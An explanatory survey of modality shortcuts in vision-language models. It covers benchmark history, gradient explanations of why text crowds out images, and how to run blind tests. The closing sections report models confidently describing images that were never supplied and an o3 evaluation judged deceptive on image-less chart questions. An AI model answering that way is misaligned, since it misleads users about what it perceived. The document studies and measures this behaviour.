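# Modality shortcuts in multimodal models and how to test for them

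## What a modality shortcut is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, a VLM may answer "yellow" even if the banana is plainly not yellow. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case. "Yellow" is correct for almost every ordinary photograph of a banana, so a model that gave this answer without using the image would get full marks on a test made of ordinary photographs, and its score would not reveal the problem.

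A modality is one kind of input, such as text, images, audio or robot sensor readings. A modality shortcut lets a model get the right answer from one modality without using another that the task's designers meant it to need. In the banana example, the model uses the text when it should use the image.

The problem is less common than the banana example suggests. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) recoloured objects in photographs to get purple bananas and green stop signs, and six open VLMs named the colour shown on 64 to 79% of the images. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models 469 recoloured objects, including a blue strawberry, and the models named the colour shown at least 86% of the time. The same models did worse when asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is while viewing the blue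 one. They were right only 18 to 56% of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the picture.

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses a harder test, with pictures that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. A picture was kept only if the model preferred the expected answer when given no image. When shown the image, eleven open models chose the answer supported by the picture in 64 to 82% of cases. Models therefore usually answer from the image, at least when they are open models and the contradiction is in plain view, but failure rates of up to about a third are still high for questions this simple.

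### How a vision-language model is built

Most current VLMs have three parts. An image encoder, usually a network already trained on images, cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector, a small network, converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model takes in the converted patches and the question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example from the company Zyphra. Its patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, and its connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token.

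Training uses the language model's ordinary task, predicting the next token. Call the image tokens v, the tokens of the question x, and the tokens of the correct answer y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the network to raise

P(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

which is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The model never has to predict the image tokens, because Shapourian and colleagues mask them out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The image therefore enters only as something the prediction may draw on. If the question by itself already makes the correct answer very probable, using the image can add little, and the formula contains no separate penalty for leaving it out.

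The language model also starts far ahead of the other parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team built a widely used family of open VLMs from a finished language model, Qwen3. For the first 67 billion tokens, the team trained only the connector and kept the encoder and language model fixed. It then trained all three together, on about a trillion tokens in the next stage alone, and mixed in text without images to preserve the model's language skills. The language model therefore had ample opportunity to learn from text that bananas are yellow before it received any images. A model's *language prior* is the answer it would favour from the question and its stored knowledge alone, without the image.

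Vankadaru and DuTell's eleven models cover eight other designs. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps image tokens separate from the text and gives the language model access to them through extra layers. Fuyu has no image encoder and passes image patches to the language model almost raw. Emu3 converts the picture into discrete codes that share a vocabulary with words. All of these models sometimes gave the expected answer when the picture contradicted it, so the problem is not limited to one way of connecting images to a language model.

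### The first visual question datasets

Researchers ran into the problem well before models of this kind existed. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released a dataset of 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, each question answered by ten people. The researchers told the question writers to stump an imaginary smart robot and to ask only questions that required the image to answer.

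This did not quite work, since Agrawal and colleagues' best question-only model scored 50.39%, and adding the image raised its score only to 57.75%. For questions that begin "How many", adding the image lowered accuracy from 43.78% to 40.33%. People scored 40.81% without the picture and 83.30% with it. The question-only model did better than people without the picture because it had learned from the training questions which answers were common in the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that some questions could be answered without the picture, and gave the example of answering "yellow" to "What color is the banana?"

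*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) counted some of these regularities. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scored 87%, because the question writers could see the photograph and people rarely ask about an object, such as a clock tower, that isn't in the picture.

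They responded with a second version of the dataset, VQA v2. For each question and picture, they showed workers 24 similar pictures and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that receives only the question must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one of the pair wrong. A question-only model trained on the old data scored 48.21% on the old test questions and 41.40% on the balanced ones. The strongest model in the comparison that used both picture and question also dropped, from 60.36% to 54.22%. Retraining it on a similar amount of balanced data raised its score on the balanced questions to 56.08%, and training on the full balanced set, about twice as large, raised it to 59.14%.

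The workers could find no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small in the original, so similar pictures did not contain it. In other cases, pictures that would change the answer were rare, such as Goyal and colleagues' example of a banana that is not yellow. Some of the questions with the strongest language priors therefore stayed unbalanced.

Later datasets went further. VQA-CP, for example, gives the training and test questions different patterns of answers. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of datasets, up to present benchmarks, as a game of cat and mouse in which each new dataset blocks one way of answering from a single input and researchers then find another.

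### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the usual general definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. It is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A difference like this between a model's training data and the data it meets later is called a *distribution shift*.

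Geirhos and colleagues also describe a literal modality shortcut in real animals. Rats in a maze appeared to distinguish subtle colours, although their eyes are poorly equipped for it. They were telling the paints apart by smell, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, define a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the visual input redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding, whatever the pattern's origin. They give the example of the question "How tall is the refrigerator in this image?" Most refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model that has learned this fact can score well without measuring anything in the image. The fact is true and useful, but it is still a shortcut in this task. The same applies to a benchmark in which "lamp"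 is too often the correct answer to questions about which object is closer to the desk. A model can use that pattern to answer without the image, whether lamps really do tend to stand near desks or the designers chose their scenes unevenly.

The two definitions can disagree. Answering with the typical height of a refrigerator works in most of the world's kitchens, so a test on photographs of new kitchens might never expose this rule, and it would hardly count as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. It clearly counts as one under Brown and colleagues' definition, which is more useful for finding out whether a model perceives anything. Whether reliance on text leads to failure under distribution shift has to be measured separately.

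The desired alternative to a shortcut is *grounding*, meaning that the answer depends on the relevant content of the input. A grounded answer about the banana changes when the banana changes colour, but not when someone repaints the wall behind it. When grounding fails, the shortcut usually comes from the text, but it can also come from the image. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, a model uses the picture and the listed options to pick the answer about a symbiotic relationship, even when the question is replaced with an unrelated one.

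### What a single score mixes together

An accuracy figure combines the effects of a property of the benchmark, a habit of the model and a limit of its visual perception. The banana example helps to distinguish them, since any of the three can lead to the answer "yellow".

If every banana in a benchmark is yellow, a model can answer questions about their colour from the text alone. Brown and colleagues call this flaw in the test an evaluation failure. They distinguish it from a training failure, in which biased training data has kept the model from learning to use the image. Testers can find an evaluation failure by asking the question without the image. If the model still correctly answers "yellow", the question cannot show whether a model uses images, though the model may still use an image when it has one. Results also depend on which model is tested, so Madaan and colleagues pool the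 answers of three models. Answering from text is not always a fault. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues point out that a question about the colour people associate with stop signs calls for it.

A model's habit of relying on text is visible only when the usual answer is wrong. Suppose a model says that the banana in a photo is yellow. We can recolor the banana purple and ask again. If the answer changes to "purple", it depends on the image. If the answer is still "yellow", the image isn't determining it, but the test doesn't show why.

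The model may have failed to perceive the colour. The photograph could be dim, or the banana only a few pixels wide, leaving the model with nothing but its prior. One can test this by asking about the same patch of colour with a question that is less likely to trigger the prior. Xie and Alanwar drew a box around the object and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" Naming the object made the six models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. The effect is real in at least five of them, but it accounts for only a minority of the wrong answers. The rest may be errors of perception, or the banana's shape may be enough to prompt "yellow" even when the question doesn't say "banana".

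As Xie and Alanwar removed colour from the photographs, the prior's relative influence grew in five of the six models. A model can therefore answer from the image when it is clear but fall back on text when it is faint, and an evaluator who tests only clear images will miss this shortcut.

*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of separation into a benchmark. One of its pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Before the decisive question, the benchmark checks that the model identifies a torch as what the statue normally holds, recognises the statue in the picture, and accepts that it is holding a sword when told so in text. The last check is needed because some models reject any statement that contradicts common sense, in text as much as in images. A model counts as relying on its language prior only if it passes all the checks and still gets the sword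 wrong from the picture alone. The checks leave a gap, at least in this example, because the recognition check covers only the statue, so a model that failed to detect the sword would look like one that ignored it.

These distinctions suggest an order for the tests. An evaluator first removes the image and compares the scores, then searches the benchmark for questions that can be answered from text alone, if necessary by training a text-only model on the test questions. Next, the evaluator tries edited images, such as the purple banana, and then prompts whose text contradicts the picture. Where the answers are wrong, further tests separate details the model failed to perceive from those it perceived but did not use. Testing the model on new data, to find out whether its reliance on text predicts failure there, is worthwhile only after these steps.

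## How training lets one input crowd out another

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The gradient sets the direction and size of each change and shrinks as the error shrinks. If the question alone leads to the right answer on most training examples, little error remains. The weights that process the image then change slowly, even when the image contains better evidence than the question.

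The banana example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, and the model has learned from the question alone to give "yellow" a probability of 0.95. Its image pathway also contains a perfect detector, which outputs 1 for a yellow banana and 0 for any other. Training strengthens the link from the detector to the answer "yellow" in proportion to the detector's output times the prediction error, averaged over all the bananas. The detector outputs 1 for 95% of them, and the error on each of those is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the average is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. For an object that is yellow half the time, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about five times as much, although the detector is equally accurate in both cases.

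### A network small enough to solve

To explain the imbalance, Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, use a two-layer linear network from earlier theoretical work. Each input has its own encoder, and the two meet only at the last step, an arrangement known as late fusion. With one number x_t for the text feature and one number x_v for the image feature, the output is

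ŷ = a_t w_t x_t + a_v w_v x_v,

where each w is an encoder weight and each a is an output weight. Write b_t for the product a_t w_t, b_v for a_v w_v, z for the target and E for the average over the training data. If training reduces half the mean squared error, each small step changes the image weights like this:

change in w_v ∝ a_v D_v

change in a_v ∝ w_v D_v

D_v = E[x_v (z − ŷ)] = E[x_v z] − b_v E[x_v²] − b_t E[x_v x_t]

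D_v, the image pathway's drive, measures how closely the image feature still tracks the error. The text pathway has a matching drive, D_t, with the subscripts swapped. The last term causes the crowding out. As the network learns the text, b_t grows, and the image's drive falls to the extent that the two features overlap. Each weight also changes in proportion to the other weight in its pathway, so a pathway that starts with tiny weights grows exponentially at a rate equal to its drive.

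Suppose the target z has mean 0 and variance 1. The text feature also has variance 1, and its correlation with z is 0.9. The image feature is 0.5z, so it determines z exactly but has a variance of only 0.25. All four weights start at 0.001.

At first the output is almost zero, so the error is almost the whole target. The text's drive is E[x_t z] = 0.9 and the image's is E[x_v z] = 0.5. The text weights grow to a size of about 1 after ln(1000)/0.9 ≈ 7.7 units of training time. By then the image weights have reached only about 0.05. The text pathway settles at b_t = 0.9, the best prediction available from text alone, and since E[x_v x_t] = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the image's drive falls to

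D_v = 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095.

At this slower rate, the image weights need about 32 more units, so the network learns the image after about 40 units, 5.2 times as long as it takes to learn the text. This ratio is 1 + (0.9 − 0.5)/0.095 for any sufficiently small starting weights. Without the text, the network would learn the image after about 14 units.

| Stage of training | b_t | b_v | Squared error | Squared error if the text stops tracking the target |
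|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text learned, image not yet | 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| End | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row describes most of the training run. The error has already dropped by 81% and barely moves, so a developer could easily think training is finished. If the text feature later loses its correlation with the target but keeps its variance, the error rises to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The shortcut in this example comes from stopping too early, because with enough further training the network would replace the text with the image and the lost correlation would do no harm.

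The input a network learns first need not be the one that reduces the error most, which Fernando and colleagues call "superficial modality preference." Here the image could remove all the error and the text only 81% of it, but the network learns the text first because the text feature is larger. Doubling the image feature to z leaves its information unchanged but raises its drive to 1. The network then learns the image first, the text's drive drops to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the text pathway has nothing left to learn.

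If the text pathway has enough weights to memorise the training examples that the text does not really predict, the training error falls to zero. The gradient that trains the image pathway then vanishes, so further training no longer helps the network learn to use the image. Fusing the inputs later also makes the network slower to learn from the image, because every extra layer in a separate encoder multiplies the gradient by one more small weight. The example is far simpler than a VLM, which is not linear and rarely starts with tiny weights everywhere.

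### Modality competition and greedy learning

Around 2020, researchers noticed that a network trained on two inputs could score lower than one trained on the better input alone. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen with a simplified kind of data. Each example belongs to one of K classes, and each class has its own pattern in each modality. The pattern is usually strong, but in a small fraction of examples (μ₁ for one modality, μ₂ for the other) it is too weak to identify the class. The network has a one-layer encoder for each modality, adds their outputs and starts from random weights.

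A network trained on a single modality fits all its training data and fails on about a fraction μ of new examples, mainly those with a weak pattern. A network trained on both also fits all its training data, but for each class it learns the pattern from only one modality. Let Γ measure how well a pattern matches the neuron that fits it best. Early in training, each step increases Γ by an amount proportional to Γ^(q−1), with q at least 3, so Γ grows faster as it gets larger, and a slight head start becomes a large lead. By the time one modality fits the data, the other's Γ is still close to its random starting value, and little error remains to raise it. A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to be learned, but one with a much weaker signal can still get the head start by chance.

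The test error of the joint network is then about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second modalities prevail. Suppose μ₁ is 2%, μ₂ is 6% and the two modalities are equally likely to prevail. Joint training then gives an error of 4%, twice that of the better modality alone. A network that had learned both patterns might fail only when both were weak, which would be 0.12% of examples if weakness in one were independent of weakness in the other.

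Huang and colleagues prove that a jointly trained encoder, tested by itself, has a real chance of a test error of at least 1/K. They compare this to random guessing, but guessing among K equally common classes gives an error of 1 − 1/K. The result is weaker than their description suggests, because the bound guarantees only about as many errors as misclassifying every example of one class.

Huang and colleagues also trained networks to classify products from photographs and text. After joint training, the image encoder scored zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that an image-only network had partly recognised. Their proof applies to shallow encoders that start from random weights and whose outputs are combined by late fusion. They explicitly exclude systems with pre-trained encoders, a group that includes most current VLMs.

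Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied the imbalance through experiments. Their greedy learner hypothesis is that a multimodal network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. Their networks had one branch per modality, with links that passed information between the branches at several layers. To measure how much a branch gains from the other modality, they defined the *conditional utilization rate*:

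u(m₁ | m₀) = (A(f₀) − A(f₀′)) / A(f₀)

u(m₁ | m₀) is the fraction of its test accuracy that the branch for modality m₀ loses when the signal it receives from modality m₁ is replaced with that signal's average over the training data. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth readings, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth signal (u(depth | colour) = 0.63), while the depth branch lost 1% without the colour signal (u(colour | depth) = 0.01).

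As a control, the researchers gave networks two identical copies of one input. Individual networks often relied on one copy, but across many training runs neither copy had an advantage. With two different inputs, the difference between the two utilization rates averaged about 0.4 for the gestures, 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects. Chance can therefore produce an imbalance in a single network, while a difference between the inputs makes networks consistently rely more on the same one.

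The digit experiment resembles the broken correlation in the linear example. Each digit came as a coloured image and a grey one, and the colour predicted the digit well in training but poorly in the evaluation data. A network trained on the grey images scored 99.14%, and one trained on both scored 45.26%. Part of this drop comes from the design, which averages the two branches' outputs even though the colour branch is usually wrong on the evaluation data. But when Wu and colleagues sped up learning from the neglected input, accuracy rose to 91.01%, which is evidence that learning speed is a cause of the imbalance as well as a sign of it.

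On the other two tasks, ordinary joint training beat the best single input, by 79.81% to 77.59% on gestures and by 90.09% to 89.34% on objects, so underusing an input does not always lower the score. All three were small classification tasks, and VLMs lack the separate answering branches that the formula requires.

Later work explains more of the timing and identifies other causes. In the linear network, the length of the delay can be calculated, and it depends on the scale of the features as well as the information they carry. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used stereo and other multi-camera images, where both sources carry the same kind of information. Early training still had a lasting effect on how well deep networks combined them, so the problem can arise even when neither source is more informative. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality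 Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) varied the starting point of joint training by first training an audio network and a visual network separately for different lengths of time, and tested 25 combinations of the two. Some combinations gave audio the advantage from the start, and too much separate training made the two inputs harder to combine.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) locates the problem in the layers that combine the inputs. Some neurons there respond to features from several modalities, so the features become entangled. Networks also tend towards simple solutions that use few independent directions. According to this theory, the two tendencies together can make a network lose a modality's information when it combines the inputs, so faster learning in the encoder might not be enough to preserve it.

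### Starting from a trained language model

A VLM's language model has learned from text before it receives any images. In the linear example, this is like starting with b_t at 0.9. The image's drive is then 0.095 from the first step, and the network takes about 73 units to learn the image, nearly twice the 40 it takes when it learns both inputs together. Without the text, it takes 14.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for VLMs. Their image encoders are usually pretrained, and their training data includes captions, whose words are often hard to predict from the preceding text. The language model makes large errors on captions that the image can reduce. If the gradient argument is right, a VLM should therefore learn to use images when the text leaves the answer uncertain and neglect them when the text nearly determines it. This would fit the earlier finding that most models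 can name the colour of a purple banana but still sometimes answer "yellow".

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* is more pessimistic. It argues that a model trained on text first, with a trained image encoder attached later, misses information available only from the combination, and it recommends training on all modalities from the beginning. This argument extrapolates from multi-camera images, and the success of VLMs trained on text first is evidence against the strongest form of the claim.

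*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how training order affects a transformer's ability to learn from labelled examples in its input. When a model trained on one modality first and received the second through a connector, the variety of the first modality's data had more effect on this ability, but when a model trained on both from scratch, the variety of the second modality's data had more effect. Label placement could also explain the reversal, because the runs from scratch put each label directly after the item from the second modality. Still, the results suggest that text does not have to dominate, at least in these small experiments.

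### Explanations specific to vision-language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers four more specific explanations: training problems whose text repeats the image, a loss computed only on text, image vectors that are too long, and image tokens that already carry a lot of meaning when they enter the language model. Some experimental intervention supports each explanation, but only the experiment on training problems changed the proposed cause largely by itself and measured how well the models then answered from the image.

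In *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL on each of two versions of a set of geometry problems. Both versions used the same fully labelled figures, but in one the text repeated all the information in the figure, and in the other it left out what the figure already showed. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions and training favours the correct ones.

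| Model and training | Accuracy with complete text | Accuracy with reduced text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 24.0% | 18.1% | 5.9 |
| 3B, trained on complete text | 62.1% | 44.8% | 17.3 |
| 3B, trained on reduced text | 51.2% | 50.5% | 0.7 |
| 7B, before training | 37.8% | 30.0% | 7.8 |
| 7B, trained on complete text | 74.2% | 53.8% | 20.5 |
| 7B, trained on reduced text | 63.4% | 60.4% | 3.0 |

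This result fits the gradient argument. When the text is complete, a model can earn the reward without reading the figure, so training puts little pressure on it to read figures better. Training on complete text still raised accuracy on the reduced-text problems substantially, by 24 points for the larger model, so the models evidently learned geometry that helped with both versions. Part of the gap may also come from practice, since each model did better than its counterpart on the version it had trained on. The results cover one subject and one family of models.

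Yao and colleagues also compared ten existing models and concluded that stronger ones tend to have larger gaps, but their figures give only mixed support. GPT-5's gap was 14 points, but they tested it on only 50 problems. Qwen3-VL had the highest score among the open models on these geometry problems and the smallest gap, at 2.7 points, so greater ability does not seem to make a wide gap unavoidable.

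The loss-based explanation starts from the fact, described earlier, that VLM training normally scores only the answer text. In *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives the image pathway only weak and indirect supervision. The pathway still receives gradients, but only for information that makes the answer more probable, so any other visual detail can disappear without raising the loss.

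Li, Zhang and colleagues found that image tokens became much more alike in the deeper layers of the language model, and they interpret this as a loss of visual information. The evidence is correlational, however. They cite earlier findings that information moves from image to text mainly in the early layers, so the visual information the model uses may have already reached the text tokens before the image tokens became alike.

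They also hid some image tokens during training and added a loss for reconstructing them. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 1.75 to 4.02 points with four image encoders and did not change with a fifth. The gain on a test of reading text in images was larger, at 19.22%. But the method also let image tokens exchange information in both directions and changed how the model represents their positions, so the gains cannot all be credited to the new loss. Higher scores on ordinary questions also do not show that a model would stop giving the usual answer when the picture contradicts it.

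Another explanation concerns the lengths, or norms, of the vectors that represent tokens. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured these lengths at the point where image tokens enter the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, an early open VLM, the image vectors averaged 40 and the text vectors 1.1. The averages were 57 and 0.9 in Qwen2.5-VL, and about 4.8 and 0.9 in Kimi-VL.

A long vector might seem likely to have more influence. In the usual design, however, each layer first rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size, computes an update from that copy and adds the update to the original. The size of the update therefore does not depend on the length of the original vector, and a long vector turns less. If C is the length of the update, φ is its angle to the vector h, and θ is the angle through which the vector turns, then

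tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ).

An update of length 1 at a right angle to a vector turns a text vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but an image vector of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. Li, Xue and colleagues argue that image tokens therefore adapt too slowly to match the text tokens that refer to them. Among the models they examined, those with a larger difference in length between image and text vectors also had a larger difference in how fast the two turned.

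In Ovis 2.5, a VLM that represents images with a fixed visual vocabulary, image vectors had an average length of 64 and text vectors 1.4, but both changed direction at almost the same rate. A difference in length therefore does not lead to different rates in every design.

The intervention added a layer that shrank image vectors to the length of text vectors before training. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, accuracy on MM-Star, a benchmark of questions about images, rose from 37.72% to 41.19%. The largest reported gain was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with no images, where accuracy rose from 45.19% to 53.21%. Matching the lengths may therefore have protected the language model from damage during training as well as improving its vision. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same layer lowered the MM-Star score by 2.26 points, but correcting for the layer's very small gradients turned that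 loss into a gain of 0.24 points. Vector lengths clearly affect training, but none of these scores separately measures how much a model relies on text.

The idea that image tokens are "denser" than text tokens has the least evidence. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) note that an image token has already passed through an encoder and may represent a recognisable part of an object, whereas a text token starts as an isolated word or fragment. They therefore propose that the language model builds up the meaning of the text in its early layers and uses the image in its late ones. Their main experiments used one model, PaliGemma-3B, and 100 to 200 images.

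One experiment copied the states of tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the model's output changed. The average change was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image representations stay nearly the same through the network. But the output would also change little if the last layers made little use of the image tokens, even if their representations had changed.

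In another experiment, replacing some image tokens with the most similar words from the caption increased the model's attention to those positions. Because the experiment used an already trained model, it does not show how the imbalance arose in training, and more attention does not necessarily mean better accuracy. The swap also changes more than density, because the language model has seen word vectors throughout its training and their lengths may differ from those of image vectors. A more direct test would train otherwise identical models on image tokens that had gone through different amounts of processing, then compare how often each model gave the expected answer when the picture contradicted it.

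## Taking the image away and reading the score

In a blind test, a model answers the same questions twice, once with the images and once without. *Blind accuracy* is the share of questions the model answers correctly without the images. The *vision-blind gap* is its accuracy with the images minus its blind accuracy. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues had to train a separate question-only model to make this comparison. Most VLMs accept text alone, so an evaluator can now run the same model both ways.

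Comparing scores from two different models can mislead. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, reports results on samples from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 31.0% without the images, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller VLM, scored 25.8% with them. The smaller model may have scored lower because it is worse at reasoning, so the gap doesn't show that the images are useless.

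The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the whole benchmark with the images and save every answer.
2. Run it again without the images, or with replacements, and leave the prompt, the order of the options and the reasoning settings unchanged.
3. Count refusals separately from wrong answers. A model that refuses to answer without an image gets a lower blind score than its guesses from the text would earn.
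4. Work out what score guessing would earn, and compare both runs with it.
5. Compare the runs question by question and category by category, as well as in total.

It is not always possible to keep the settings the same. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because some runs without images looped endlessly at high effort. The change made no significant difference to accuracy on the datasets they checked.

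Comparing answers question by question is worthwhile because the gap shows only the net effect of the images. If the images in a 1,000-question benchmark turn 300 wrong answers into right ones and 100 right answers into wrong ones, the gap is only 20 points, although the images changed 400 answers. Some answers also change by chance. Asadi and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a model's output varies from run to run. Running the test with images twice would show how much of the change is random.

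### What to put in the image's place

Leaving the image out is the simplest choice and matches what happens when an upload fails, but some models will not run without an image. Lan, Sun and colleagues therefore used a plain black image for the "no image" condition in *Seeing without Looking* (2026). They tested seven open VLMs, mainly on 300 questions from the POPE benchmark about whether a named object is in a photograph.

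With the black image, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, which is about chance. But most of the models were not guessing at random. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* reports that when the models could also answer "unknown", four of the seven answered "no" to all 300 questions, which was correct for 151 of them. "No" is also a sensible answer when the question is whether a black image contains a baseball glove, because the image is evidence that the glove is absent. A missing image would give no evidence either way.

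Models can respond differently to noise than to a black image. When Lan and colleagues mixed each photograph with 75% random noise, Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" for 78% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%, but neither ever chose it for the black image. The other five models chose it for at most 16% of the questions with noisy images. Only InternVL3-8B chose it for the black image, on 11% of the questions. An evaluator's conclusion about whether Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B report a lack of visual evidence would therefore depend on whether the test used black images or noise.

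The remaining choice is to show the model a real image that belongs to another question. Madaan and colleagues prefer this because blank images and empty questions are unlike a model's normal inputs, so its response to them is hard to predict. A swapped image is still an ordinary image, and the swap breaks only its link to the question.

Swapping images also has a drawback, because the wrong image can mislead a model that looks at it. A model asked the colour of a banana while shown a street may name the colour of a car, although it would have answered "yellow" with no image. Its score would then understate how well it can answer from the text alone. A swapped image can also support the right answer by accident, as when the question is whether the picture contains a person. Running the test both with no image and with swapped images helps to separate these effects. If the two scores differ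 widely, the replacement is affecting the result.

### Swapping the question as well

Madaan and colleagues swap questions as well as images, which gives four conditions:

| Condition | Image | Question | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct | Correct | Ordinary accuracy |
| Text only | From another item | Correct | What the model can do from the text |
| Image only | Correct | From another item | What it can do without the right question |
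| Random | From another item | From another item | What it can do by chance |

In their worked examples, the answer options stay in place when the question changes, so the "image only" condition also includes the options. The random condition is more informative than a theoretical chance level because it also reflects biases such as favouring the first option.

They ran the four conditions on 23 benchmarks, taking the majority vote of three sizes of the open model Cambrian-1. Only four benchmarks needed both the image and the question: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. In POPE and MME, some questions about an image have the answer "yes" and others "no", so neither the image nor the question is enough by itself.

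On most of the other benchmarks, the text alone raised accuracy considerably. Text-only accuracy was 35 percentage points above the random condition on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. The difference was 26 points on GQA, 17.5 on ScienceQA and 11 on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Overall accuracy can also hide a shortcut. On the COCO questions, text-only accuracy was barely above chance overall but substantial for questions about the relative positions of objects.

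More surprisingly, models can answer some questions in newer benchmarks without seeing the right question text, although designers built many of these benchmarks to prevent answers from text alone. On MMBench, accuracy without the right question was 41 points above random. Madaan and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on the image in MMMU-Pro, MM-Star, SEED-Bench, TextVQA and several others. This can happen when only one option fits the picture. If a photograph shows a dog and the options are a dog, a bus, a piano and a lake, the model can pick the dog without the question.

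They conclude that efforts to remove text-only shortcuts have often introduced image-only ones. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the evidence comes from comparing different benchmarks. Measuring one benchmark before and after its designers filtered it would be a stronger test.

Larger models did not solve the problem. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smaller ones with both inputs, with text only and with the image only. Madaan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models get better at exploiting single inputs. But a model that knows more should improve in every condition, so the increase doesn't show that the larger model relies less on combining the text and image when it has both.

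### Answers about images that are not there

In a blind run, testers can record accuracy and also whether the model points out that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues use the term *mirage* for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. To measure how often models produce mirages, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent each question as written, with no image, no further instructions and no hint that anything was missing.

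GPT-5 then read each response and judged whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The average rate across the categories was above 60% for every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding instructions common in benchmark runs raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

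The judge's instructions are looser than the definition of a mirage, because the judge checks whether the response contains a caveat, not whether it describes an image. A general explanation of rib fractures, with no claim to see one, could therefore count as a mirage. Each category also has only ten questions, so a single response changes its rate by ten percentage points. The overall result is still good evidence that the behaviour was common, because only a very large judging error would overturn it.

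OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a similar test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI classified 87% of the responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, but only 9% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. It had trained GPT-5 for this situation by giving it some requests that lacked important content, such as the image a question referred to, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do the task.

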